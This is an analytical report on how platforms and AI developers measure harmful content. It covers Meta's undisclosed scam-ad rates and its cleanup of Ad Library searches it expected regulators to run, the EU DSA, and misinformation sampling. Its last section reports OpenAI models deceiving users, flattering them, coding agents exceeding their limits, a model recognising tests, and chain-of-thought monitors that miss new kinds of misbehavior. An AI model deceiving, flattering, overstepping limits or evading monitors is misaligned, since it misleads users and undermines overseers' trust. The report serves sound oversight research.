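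Meta also had rates for individual markets. Reuters found that nearly a fifth of Meta's $18 billion in advertising revenue from China in 2024 came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content (Fortune, 2025). Meta calculated that about 18% of its advertising in Taiwan broke at least one of its rules against false advertising or the sale of banned products. Both figures cover more than scams, and neither is a share of views, but they are strong evidence that Meta could have produced a rate.

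### How Meta changed what searches of its ad library returned

In 2018, Meta introduced the Ad Library, a public database where anyone can search the ads on Facebook and Instagram. Reuters reported at the end of 2025, based on internal documents from the previous four years, that Meta had worked to make scam ads harder for regulators and journalists to find there (republished in Carrier Management, 2025).

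The effort began in Japan in 2024. Regulators there were upset about scam ads, and Meta feared that they would force it to verify the identity of every advertiser. Meta estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. Its staff realized that Japanese officials were searching the library as a "simple test" of how well the company dealt with scams.

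Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads in the library. They ran those searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and Meta's platforms. They described the goal as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams and making problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". After a few months, they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and they found none in the last four days of the effort.

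In a hypothetical example, a platform has a million ads, of which 50,000 are scams. A regulator's usual searches return 10,000 ads, including 2,000 scams. The company runs the same searches and deletes those 2,000 ads. The scammers then post 2,000 new ones, worded so that the regulator's searches don't find them.

| | Before the cleanup | After the cleanup | After scammers return |
|---|---|---|---|
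| All ads on the platform | 1,000,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Scam ads on the platform | 50,000 | 48,000 | 50,000 |
| Scam share of all ads | 5% | 4.8% | 5% |
| Ads the regulator finds | 10,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Scam ads the regulator finds | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Scam share of the regulator's results | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The cleanup removes only 4% of the scams, but to the regulator the problem seems to disappear. The regulator's original figure of 20% also overestimated the platform's rate, because searching for "guaranteed profit" finds more scams than picking ads at random. The regulator could still have used the same searches to track changes over time, as long as the company wasn't specifically cleaning up those results.

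Stone told Reuters that removing scam ads from the library was not misleading, because doing so also removes them from Meta's platforms. He said staff regularly check the library for scams because a drop in the number they find there reflects a drop across the platform. He also said user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

Meta deleted the ads, and users in Japan were better off without them. But Stone's inference works only if the searches are representative of the rest of the platform, and they stop being representative once staff choose which ads to delete by running the same searches. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater". Meta could answer him by publishing the share of scams in a random sample of ad views in Japan before and after the cleanup.

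A prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule that Meta had feared. It isn't known whether the cleaner search results influenced that decision. Meta later added the tactic to a "general global playbook" used in markets including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Staff built keyword lists for each country "to mimic what regulators may search for".

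Meta also changed the library itself so that searches now show only active ads by default, which hides past scams unless the user changes the setting. This gives a fairer picture of what is running today but makes it easier to overlook how much fraud people saw last month. When an ad appears in a new search, Meta's systems also check it again for violations. This should catch more scams, but only ads that appear in searches get this extra check. If a researcher repeats a search a week later and finds fewer scams, the first search may have caused part of the drop.

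A regulator that measures scam ads only in its own country can also miss those that move elsewhere. After Taiwan required Meta to verify all advertisers, Meta found that its systems showed the ads blocked there more often to users in other countries. Taiwan's government reported that investment scam ads had fallen by 96%, although it attributed this to several measures, including its own AI system for scanning ads.

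### Denominators, private rates and altered samples

Twitter chose a denominator that made sense for advertisers but left out an unknown number of bots. The company published its definition, so a careful reader could see that the 5% did not cover every account. A second rate for all active accounts would have shown how much the choice mattered.

Meta published a count of the scam ads it removed but kept its estimates of their prevalence private. It could fix this by publishing an estimate along with the method and its known weaknesses, as it already does for other kinds of violating content.

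Cleaning up the results of searches that regulators were likely to run is more serious, because it undermines evidence that outsiders collect for themselves. Readers can question Twitter's denominator or ask Meta for a rate, but an official who searches the ad library and finds no scams has little reason to suspect the result. Regulators can guard against this by drawing random samples that the company cannot predict, or by recording the ads shown to a panel of users, as The Markup did with posts.

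## What the EU Digital Services Act requires and has produced

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, regulates online intermediaries in the EU. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must report on their content moderation, assess the risks their services create, undergo a yearly audit and give researchers data. The law does not require them to publish a prevalence figure.

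### The four duties

| Duty | Articles | What the largest platforms must do | Figures the law asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports | 15, 24, 42 | Report on content moderation every six months | Counts of official orders, user notices, restricted items, complaints, disputes and suspensions; error rates of automated moderation; moderators by language; users by country |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | 34, 35 | Assess systemic risks every year and take measures against them | None specified |
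| Independent audit | 37 | Pay for a yearly audit of compliance | None beyond the auditor's opinions |
| Data access | 40 | Give data to regulators and qualified researchers | Whatever a valid request covers |

The accuracy and error rates of automated moderation are the only rates of this kind on the list, and they describe the company's decisions, not what users saw. Like the proactive rate, an error rate for removals does not change with the number of violating posts the software misses. Article 42, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA*, adds detail about the moderators for each official EU language. This detail helps identify neglected languages, but it also does not show how much harmful content people saw.

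A prevalence figure fits better under Article 34, which requires companies to consider how severe and how probable each risk is. A share of views would be reasonable evidence of probability, but a company can also describe a risk as low or moderate and explain its reasoning in words. Regulators can demand data to check compliance, so the European Commission, the EU's executive body, could ask Meta for the samples behind its prevalence figures, but Meta would not have to publish them.

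The EU has come closest to asking for prevalence figures in a voluntary code, the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, whose signatories commit to measures against false and misleading content. The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-backed network of researchers and fact-checkers, proposed a set of indicators for judging whether the code works. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano et al., 2026) describes prevalence as a foundational indicator among them and one of the hardest to measure. The code became a benchmark for DSA compliance in July 2025, but a company can avoid its commitments by not signing up to them. Early that year, every platform signatory except LinkedIn withdrew from some of the code's measures against paying people who spread disinformation.

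### The common template

Early DSA reports used different formats, categories and reporting periods. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* called meaningful comparison between platforms effectively impossible. Since July 2025, companies have had to collect data for a common template of machine-readable tables. The largest companies report on January to June by the end of August, and on July to December by the end of February. They published the first harmonized reports in February 2026, and the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* links to a second round from August.

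According to the European Commission, people can now compare, for example, the number of moderation decisions about cyber violence, the protection of minors or scams. The template's categories also match those in the DSA Transparency Database, a public collection of "statements of reasons", in which platforms explain individual decisions to remove or restrict content. Anyone can therefore check a platform's totals against its individual records, much as Grimm checked companies' reports of child abuse material against NCMEC's.

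Comparing platforms is harder. Maynard's *Building a Cross-Platform DSA View* puts the harmonized data for 30 services into one dashboard but warns that each platform still defines "hate speech" in its own policies. If Meta permits an insult that TikTok forbids, their counts will differ even if their users post the same things. An analysis from HIIG, a Berlin research institute, argued that the template could fix only some of the weaknesses in earlier reports and might create new problems.

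*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first harmonized reports of eight platforms with the 630 million statements of reasons they had submitted to the DSA database for the second half of 2025. All eight platforms had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness. Some had followed different procedures for the report and the database, so the two contradicted each other.

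One seemingly precise figure in YouTube's report can't be right. The report gives 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. Businesses can also count as users under the DSA, but adding 8.5 million enterprises and 2 million foreign tourists brings the total to only 28.5 million. Google, which owns YouTube, complained in the report that the Commission had given no precise instructions for counting users. It also suggested that privacy protections might make it count a person with several devices more than once. Trujillo and colleagues found this second explanation hard to accept because the figures refer to signed-in users. Google also accepts in the report that the number of users should generally not exceed the number of people plus enterprises.

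A mistake like this distorts every rate that uses the number of users as its denominator. If YouTube had made 470,000 moderation decisions affecting Dutch users, the rate would be 10 decisions per 1,000 users based on the published user count, but 26 per 1,000 based on 18 million users.

The law requires platforms to submit statements of reasons to the database "without undue delay". YouTube did better on timeliness, generally submitting them within a day. X submitted almost none for the first 56 days of the half-year, and then took a median of 30.9 days from decision to submission. TikTok's median was 17.6 days, and it submitted nothing on 36 days. A researcher studying how X moderated posts in the week before an election might have to wait until after the vote for most of the records.

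No one could calculate prevalence even from perfect reports in this format, because the template collects decisions about content, not samples of views.

### What the risk assessments contain

Article 34, as reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, requires the largest companies to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their services. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. Companies must also describe what they have done about each risk, and must publish the assessment together with the audit report within three months of receiving the audit.

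*Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* (Bernard, 2025) calls the assessments rare documents in which technology companies publicly confront the risks their platforms may pose to society. Critics agree that publication is valuable but say that readers can't tell whether the countermeasures work. An analysis in Verfassungsblog (2025) found that the reports do not explain in detail which methods companies used or how effective their measures were. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, reviewed the second round of assessments using four tests, one of which was whether outsiders could measure how effective a company's measures were.

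Suppose a platform adds a warning screen to videos about self-harm and reports that it has lowered the risk to teenagers from high to medium. To check this, a reader would need to know how often teenagers saw such videos before and after the change, which a count of warning screens would not show.

Platforms can fairly reply that some of the risks are hard to quantify. A company can sample views of terrorist propaganda, but there is no accepted way to measure damage to civic discourse. Verfassungsblog also cautioned that a compulsory template for these reports could be counterproductive. Still, the difficulty of measuring some risks does not justify leaving out numbers for others, and Meta already has prevalence figures for several kinds of illegal or harmful content.

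Companies may remove confidential information from the public version. According to European Commission guidance, they must justify each redaction and cannot claim that a whole report is confidential. They must also keep the documents that support an assessment for three years and give them to the Commission on request, so the Commission may see figures that the public does not.

### What the auditors concluded

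Most of the large platforms failed their latest audits overall, although auditors were satisfied with most of the individual obligations they checked. *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), by the accounting firm KPMG, compares the 2025 audit reports of 21 platforms and two search engines. Nineteen of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion. Only the adult site Stripchat received a fully positive one, and Snapchat's was positive with comments. The auditors issued no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram because the Commission had so many investigations open.

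Of the auditors' opinions on individual obligations, 79% were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative, compared with 11% negative a year earlier. X received no negative opinion on any obligation, but its auditor gave it a negative overall opinion because of the Commission's investigations. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason, so the overall opinions are a poor basis for comparing platforms.

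The obligation-level percentages have their own weaknesses. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in 2024 but the highest share of them in 2025. Its 2025 auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion once for every obligation in the article, so a single failed article could add several negatives. Even without this problem, the ranking would measure compliance with the law's procedures, not how harmful each platform is.

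These are the results for four obligations that matter most for disclosure:

| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (34.1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Mitigate those risks (35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Publish a transparency report (15.1) | 43% | 30% | 22% | 4% |
| Include the extra details required of the largest platforms (42.2) | 43% | 33% | 14% | 10% |

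KPMG attributed the many comments on risk assessment to the fact that Articles 34 and 35 can be interpreted broadly and subjectively, and concluded that companies and auditors need more guidance. An auditor can easily check whether a company published a report by the deadline, but it is much harder to judge whether the company reduced a risk enough, because the law sets no threshold. Auditors found that companies often failed to connect their measures to anything measurable. The protection of minors may become easier to judge, because the Commission issued guidelines on it in July 2025 and KPMG expects these to become the main benchmark.

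Several platforms also left out error rates for their automated moderation or did not break them down by language. These gaps are serious because the law requires very few rates. Some auditors found that figures in the published reports did not match the companies' internal data.

A DSA auditor has more reason to examine how a company moderates content than EY had in its voluntary assessment of Meta. But the auditor checks compliance with the DSA and any codes the company has signed, so a prevalence figure that Meta publishes by choice falls outside the audit unless Meta uses it as evidence in a risk assessment.

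### How researchers can get data

The law gives researchers one route to public data and another to internal data. Researchers apply to the platform itself for public data, such as posts and view counts, under Article 40(12). They must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. Both universities and nonprofit organizations can use this route.

To get access to a platform's internal data, a researcher must first become a "vetted researcher". The procedure took effect in late October 2025 under a delegated act, which contains detailed rules that the Commission adopts to implement a law. The researcher applies through the Commission's online portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator responsible for the DSA. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters decides on the application. For many large American platforms,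 that country is Ireland.

Applicants must belong to a research organization, disclose who funds the work and explain how they will protect the data. They must also show that they need the data to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures companies take against those risks, and promise to publish the results free of charge. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only if it doesn't have the data or if handing them over would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides whether to change the request.

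Researchers could use this procedure to check the labels behind a prevalence figure, which outsiders have never been able to do. A researcher could ask Meta for a sample of the views its reviewers labeled, with the labels, and have independent reviewers label them again. Meta might object that the sample contains private posts and offer access on its own secure computers instead. The request would probably have to be limited to views in the EU, so the results would not fully test a worldwide figure. A researcher could also ask for everything that a sample of users saw in a week, which would show how unevenly harmful views are spread among users.

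Enforcement so far has concentrated on public data. In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, for three violations. First, X had obstructed researchers' access to public data, partly by forbidding them in its terms of service to collect the data themselves. Second, according to KPMG, X's advertising archive lacked essential information and was hard to access. Third, the Commission considered X's paid blue check marks misleading because users could take them as proof of identity.

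In October 2025 the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were also in breach. It said that their burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. These findings are accusations that the companies can answer before the Commission makes a final decision, so they carry less weight than the decision against X.

None of the 2025 audits gave a negative opinion on data access, but KPMG reports that auditors did only limited testing of this obligation and that open investigations restricted what they could conclude. The audits are therefore weak evidence against the Commission's findings. The experience of a group that tried to measure misinformation is better evidence of how access worked in practice.

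### Science Feedback's measurement of misinformation

Meta told the UK Parliament that it could not provide a prevalence figure for misinformation. Science Feedback, a French fact-checking organization, tried to estimate one from outside the platforms, with partners that included three other fact-checking organizations and a Spanish university. Its *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025) covers Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain.

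In December 2024, the group invoked Article 40(12) and asked each platform for a random sample of 200,000 public posts per language. Only LinkedIn provided one. X refused within three weeks, saying the project did not meet the DSA's requirements, and had not answered an appeal eight months later. Meta and YouTube did not reply to reminders. TikTok granted access to its research interface at the end of March 2025, too late for the first round.

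For the other five platforms, the group searched for about 100 keywords per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Between March 17 and April 13, 2025, it assembled 2.6 million posts, including those from LinkedIn, with about 24 billion views. It used a language model to remove irrelevant posts, such as celebrity gossip, then drew 500 posts per platform in each country, or 12,000 in total. A post with a million views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000, so the sample reflected what people saw more than what they posted.

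One fact-checker in each country labeled all the posts, and a second independently labeled a fifth of them. They agreed 87.5% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The group then calculated:

misinformation rate = misinformation ÷ (misinformation + credible posts + unverifiable posts)

"Unverifiable" mostly means opinion. The formula leaves out irrelevant posts, as well as abusive posts and "borderline" ones that support a misleading story without stating anything false. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) repeated the exercise in October 2025. These are both sets of results, with 95% ranges:

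| Platform | Spring 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20.2% (17.7–22.6%) | 25.0% (22.6–27.5%) |
| Facebook | 13.4% (11.5–15.4%) | 14.9% (13.2–16.8%) |
| YouTube | 8.5% (6.9–10.2%) | 12.3% (10.6–13.9%) |
| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2%) | 10.6% (9.0–12.2%) |
| Instagram | 8.0% (6.4–9.4%) | 7.7% (6.5–9.2%) |
| LinkedIn | 2.3% (1.3–3.2%) | 1.0% (0.5–1.5%) |

Science Feedback calls this rate prevalence, but its denominator is much smaller than Meta's. TikTok's 20% is a share of views of informative or opinionated posts on a few contentious topics, not of all views. If such posts made up 5% of all TikTok views, and there were no misinformation elsewhere, misinformation would account for about 1% of all views. Restricting the denominator is defensible, because someone who wants to know how reliable health videos are doesn't need to count football clips. But it means that the 20% can't be meaningfully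 compared with Meta's 0.02–0.03% for hate speech.

The choice of keywords probably raised the rates. Half of them were neutral, such as "migrants". The rest were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam", and the fact-checkers dropped any of these whose first 20 search results contained no widely viewed misinformation. If misinformation made up 10% of the views found with neutral keywords and 40% of those found with the others, and each half of the list brought in equally many views, the measured rate would be 25%, even if the neutral searches better reflected what people usually see.

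Science Feedback argued that weighting posts by views reduces distortions from the platforms' search tools. This is true for widely viewed posts that appear somewhere in the results, but weighting can't add posts the searches missed. For Facebook and Instagram, the group depended on a Meta research tool that lets users download posts only from larger or verified accounts, so the group missed posts that spread only through small, unverified ones.

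Amarasinghe and colleagues, several of whom worked on the project, later tested how much the results depended on the choice of keywords. They repeatedly drew new sets from the original list, allowing repeats, and recalculated the rate each time. They also simulated mistakes by the first fact-checker. Accounting for both sources of uncertainty widened TikTok's range to 14.8–26.9%. The ranges for Facebook and Instagram stayed narrow, but mainly because the researchers had no keyword records for those platforms. The method also can't correct the original list's tilt toward misinformation, because every new set shares it.

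LinkedIn's low rate also calls for caution, because the company supplied a random sample of posts, apparently without the keyword searches that favored misinformation elsewhere. LinkedIn may well be the most reliable of the six platforms, since people post there under their professional identities, but the sampling also made a low rate more likely.

Averaging across countries hides large differences. In the reanalysis, the rate on TikTok was 43% in French and 7.6% in Polish. Part of the gap could come from stricter labeling in France, since a different fact-checker labeled the posts in each language. But the second reviewers' corrections did not narrow the gap, raising the rate across all platforms from 17.5% to 19.7% in French and from 6.0% to 6.7% in Polish.

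The rate rose clearly on TikTok and YouTube between the two rounds and changed little on Facebook, X and Instagram. TikTok and YouTube are also the two platforms where the group changed how it collected data. In spring it used software that imitated a user's searches, and it accepted any video published in 2025. In October it used the companies' research interfaces and accepted only videos from that month. A slanted keyword list would distort both rounds in roughly the same way, so the comparison could still be valid. It is much less likely to be valid when the collection method changes, so the rises are weak evidence that misinformation spread.

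The estimate for X and both ends of its range are identical in the two reports, to one decimal place. This may be a coincidence, but Science Feedback could rule out a copying error by publishing the underlying counts.

The group also tested whether language models could replace the fact-checkers. The best models available to the group in 2025 identified misinformation with 50–70% accuracy, depending on the language, and were expensive to use because they looked up facts online. The group decided to keep using human labels.

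Access had improved only slightly by the second round. LinkedIn was still the only platform to supply a random sample. According to Science Feedback, no platform cooperated on non-public data, such as how much accounts earned from misleading posts.

Science Feedback proposed that regulators require platforms to supply random samples of public posts from each EU country, large enough to estimate a rate to within 2 or 3 percentage points. Each sample would come with a signed description of what it includes and how the platform drew it, and the starting number for the random selection. An auditor could then redraw the sample and check that the platform had left nothing out. This would prevent a platform from quietly cleaning up the sample, as Meta did with the results of ad searches it expected regulators to run.

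For a misinformation rate of 20%, about 1,500 labeled posts would give a margin of error of 2 percentage points. That margin would be useless for hate speech, whose prevalence Meta puts at a few hundredths of a percent. Measuring hate speech would require the much larger or stratified samples that Meta uses, and the same auditor could check how the company drew them.

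## Rates AI developers have published from real use

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both published rates based on real use. As with Meta's prevalence figures, each company decided what to count, drew the sample and labeled it. Most of the labelers were language models, which let the companies cover very large numbers of conversations without having employees read them.

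### Users in distress and bad answers from ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal intent, or unusually strong emotional attachment when they use ChatGPT. It gives each estimate as a share of weekly active users and as a share of messages. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users for October 2025, the month of OpenAI's estimates. With that many users, even the smallest share of users comes to more than half a million people.

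| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week, at 800 million users | Share of messages | Reported cut in bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | About 80% |

Some people show more than one kind of sign, so the total is somewhere between 1.2 million and 3 million people a week.

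Dividing the share of messages that contain signs of psychosis or mania by the share of users who show such signs gives a rough estimate of how often the signs appear in those users' messages. If these users send as many messages as everyone else, the result is about one in seven. The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI counted only explicit signs in the share of users but included implicit ones in the share of messages.

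OpenAI defined each problem in detail, asked outside experts to review the definitions and used a detection system to find matching conversations. It called the results initial estimates that might change materially. It also said that a system sensitive enough to catch a useful share of such rare cases will raise false alarms, but it did not publish how often its system raised them or how many cases it missed. The true numbers could therefore be well above or below the estimates.

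All these shares describe users, not AI misbehavior. A higher share of users telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts next year might only mean that more people in distress had started to use it. Misbehavior would be a bad answer, such as one that helps someone plan a suicide or agrees that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts.

OpenAI reported that an update to ChatGPT had reduced by 65% to 80% the rate of answers that fell short of its standards, compared with the version of GPT-5 released that August, but it did not publish how often ChatGPT answered badly. Suppose a million conversations a week contain signs of suicidal intent. A 65% cut would reduce the number of bad answers from 100,000 to 35,000 if the older version answered 10% of them badly, or from 10,000 to 3,500 if it answered 1% badly. OpenAI presumably had the rates before and after the update, since it needed them to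 calculate the reduction.

OpenAI's test scores do not show how often its models give bad answers in real use. The company chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, and it warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share of bad answers fell from 73% to 8%, a cut of 89%, compared with 65% in real traffic. On the suicide test, it fell from 23% to 9%, a cut of 61%, which is close to the real-use figure.

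More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with this work. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 answers to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than with GPT-4o, an older model. This is useful evidence of improvement, but OpenAI recruited the clinicians, and their reviews did not test its estimates of how many users were in distress. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so a published rate of bad answers would depend noticeably on whose judgment OpenAI used.

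The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* mentions experts' concern that chatbots can encourage emotional dependency and reinforce harmful thought patterns. Someone who was already delusional and someone whose delusion grew over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT each count once in the weekly share.

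OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models, so later models have test scores in these areas, but those scores do not update its published estimates of the share of users affected. OpenAI also warned that future measurements might not be directly comparable, because its definitions and tools would keep changing. It still deserves credit for publishing rough estimates and disclosing their weaknesses, which Meta did not do with its internal estimates of scam advertising.

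### Deception in ordinary conversations

In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI came closer to a prevalence figure for AI misbehavior by estimating how often its models deceive users. Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe the model's tests and risks.

OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions the model took. For example, o3, an earlier OpenAI model, sometimes claimed to have finished tasks it had not. To estimate the rate of deception, OpenAI used a large set of conversations representative of real use, with responses from o3 and from a nearly final version of GPT-5's reasoning model. An automated monitor read each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive.

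Reading the chain of thought helps to separate deception from honest error. If a model gives the wrong date for a battle, a reader can't tell from the answer alone whether the model was mistaken or made the date up. If the model wrote in its reasoning that it could not find the date, but then confidently states one, the monitor has grounds to flag the response. Factual errors are more common than deception. In conversations similar to real use, OpenAI found at least one major error in 4.8% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning model and 22% of o3's.

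OpenAI tested the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations. It estimated that 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and that the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. If both percentages held in real use, the true rate for GPT-5 would be about 2.0%, because the false alarms and misses would nearly cancel out. But OpenAI did not describe the mix of conversations in its test set. If deception was more common there than in real use, a larger share of the monitor's flags would be false in real use, for the same reason that a few wrong labels can inflate Meta's figures.

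If 2.1% of responses are deceptive, someone who gets 50 answers a week would receive about one deceptive answer in that time. How much this matters depends on the type of deception. OpenAI acknowledged that the total combines minor cases with more worrying ones, and it charted the types separately. GPT-5 did worse than o3 on only one type, deciding not to cite sources when its instructions required citations. Many of those cases had no relevant sources to cite. A reader who sees only the 2.1% figure can't tell how many cases were like these and how many were false claims to have fixed a program.

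The same system card shows how poorly test results predict rates in real use. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images, 87% of o3's responses were deceptive, compared with 4.8% in ordinary conversations. OpenAI had designed the test to provoke made-up answers, and few users ask about an image without including one.

For sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, OpenAI again published only relative changes. In a random sample of responses from early trials, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less prevalent among paying users. Readers cannot tell from these figures how often GPT-5 was sycophantic.

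### How OpenAI changed the measurement

OpenAI kept publishing deception rates for later models but changed how it obtained the responses. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reported a rate of 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, based on trials in which some users received the model before its release. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) used a method that does not require showing users the new model.

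| Model | Date | Where the responses came from | Deception reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | August 2025 | Conversations representative of real use | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning model) | August 2025 | The same, with a nearly final version | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | Trials with users before release | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | New answers to GPT-5.2 users' conversations | Rates by type |
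| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | New answers to GPT-5.4 users' conversations | Rates by type, some higher and some lower than GPT-5.4's |

For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with the previous model and removed details that could identify the user. It then deleted the last answer in each conversation, had the new model write a replacement and labeled the result automatically. This produces a rate before the new model is released, so OpenAI can still delay the release if the rate looks bad. This forecast may differ from the rate in real use, because the earlier answers in each conversation came from the old model and people may use the new one differently.

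OpenAI tested the method by publicly committing to predictions of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 kinds of undesirable behavior. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* reports that the work covered four models and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 estimates before they could see its real-use data, so they could not adjust the forecasts to fit it. The Decoder judged that the method held up, but OpenAI was more cautious in April, writing that the method could predict whether rates would rise very significantly but that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased.

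OpenAI also used the method to estimate that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's conversation turns would potentially violate its harassment policy, compared with about 0.047% for GPT-5.4. These figures are weak evidence that harassment rose by a fifth, because OpenAI based them on conversations from different periods and with different models. OpenAI expected the real rates to be lower, since both figures leave out ChatGPT's other safeguards.

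Labeling errors can also distort these rates. GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations had caused false alarms. If the software deletes a person's name from a user's message, for instance, a correct answer about that person could look invented. OpenAI said it would investigate further.

OpenAI also changed what it counted for GPT-5.4, adding two types of deception it had found in GPT-5.1: requesting unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources. Adding types makes a measure more complete, but a new total would not be comparable with the old one, just as Meta's figures changed meaning when it rewrote its hate speech rules.

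### Coding agents inside OpenAI

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also measured misbehavior by agents that write software for its own staff. These measurements are more relevant than the chat figures to AI systems acting outside their authorized scope. OpenAI replayed parts of recent agent runs with the new model and had a monitor rate the severity of the final step from 0 to 4.

Replaying an agent is harder than replaying a chat because the agent changes files and uses other software, so OpenAI built a simulator to imitate those tools' responses. When OpenAI asked another model to choose the real run from a pair containing a real run and a simulated one, it was right 52.5% of the time, slightly better than chance.

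The monitor rated 0.01% of cases at severity 3 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and none at severity 4. OpenAI's description does not include the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate an upper limit on the severity 4 rate. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often overall, mostly in minor ways. It sometimes ignored limits on which code it could change or took action when the user had only asked a question. OpenAI cautioned that these results do not directly measure safety outside the company, since its customers use agents for different work.

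The monitor was good at recognizing known types of serious misbehavior. It gave a rating of severity 3 or higher 97.6% of the time on 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labeled severity 3. The figure was 69% on 63 borderline cases.

OpenAI then tested how well the monitor rated types of misbehavior missing from its instructions, by removing each type in turn and having it rate the examples again. The monitor still gave 95% of the severity 3 cases a rating of at least 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. OpenAI's staff mainly review cases rated 3 or 4, so they could overlook many serious cases of a new type. OpenAI said it was developing ways to send reviewers unusual cases that had lower ratings.

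Users' reactions can reveal some types of misbehavior missing from the list. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a reasoning model to find failures from how people respond. A reply such as "I told you not to touch that file" is a good clue even if no one has defined the fault in advance. But this works only when the user notices the failure.

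### Who could check OpenAI's rates

Outside testing of GPT-5 did not check OpenAI's 2.1% figure, which came from real conversations. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* measured deceptive actions in 24 artificial environments. In 14% of samples, GPT-5 showed awareness that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), so Apollo could not rule out that the model behaves better in tests than in real use. Rates from real conversations are valuable partly because they avoid this problem, but Apollo would have needed access to those conversations to confirm OpenAI's figure.

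*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), an OpenAI study, examined whether outsiders could use public collections of conversations to predict how models misbehave in real use. Outsiders could then replay the same conversations with several companies' models and compare the results. The method would miss problems that arise mainly in private conversations, since people who agree to publish their chats may discuss different things from those who don't.

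The monitoring may become less reliable. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company reported that the model was less "monitorable" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its misbehavior was harder to detect through monitoring. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak said he was "deeply worried" by this trend and that monitorability had no good substitute.

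If a model's chain of thought became less readable, the monitor would miss more deception and the published deception rate would look better. If the monitor caught half as many deceptive responses as before, the measured rate could fall by up to half even though the model deceived users just as often. A deception rate therefore needs a new estimate of the monitor's accuracy for each model.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring for misaligned behavior to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. That could give it the data to publish a rate for customers' agents as well as its own staff's.

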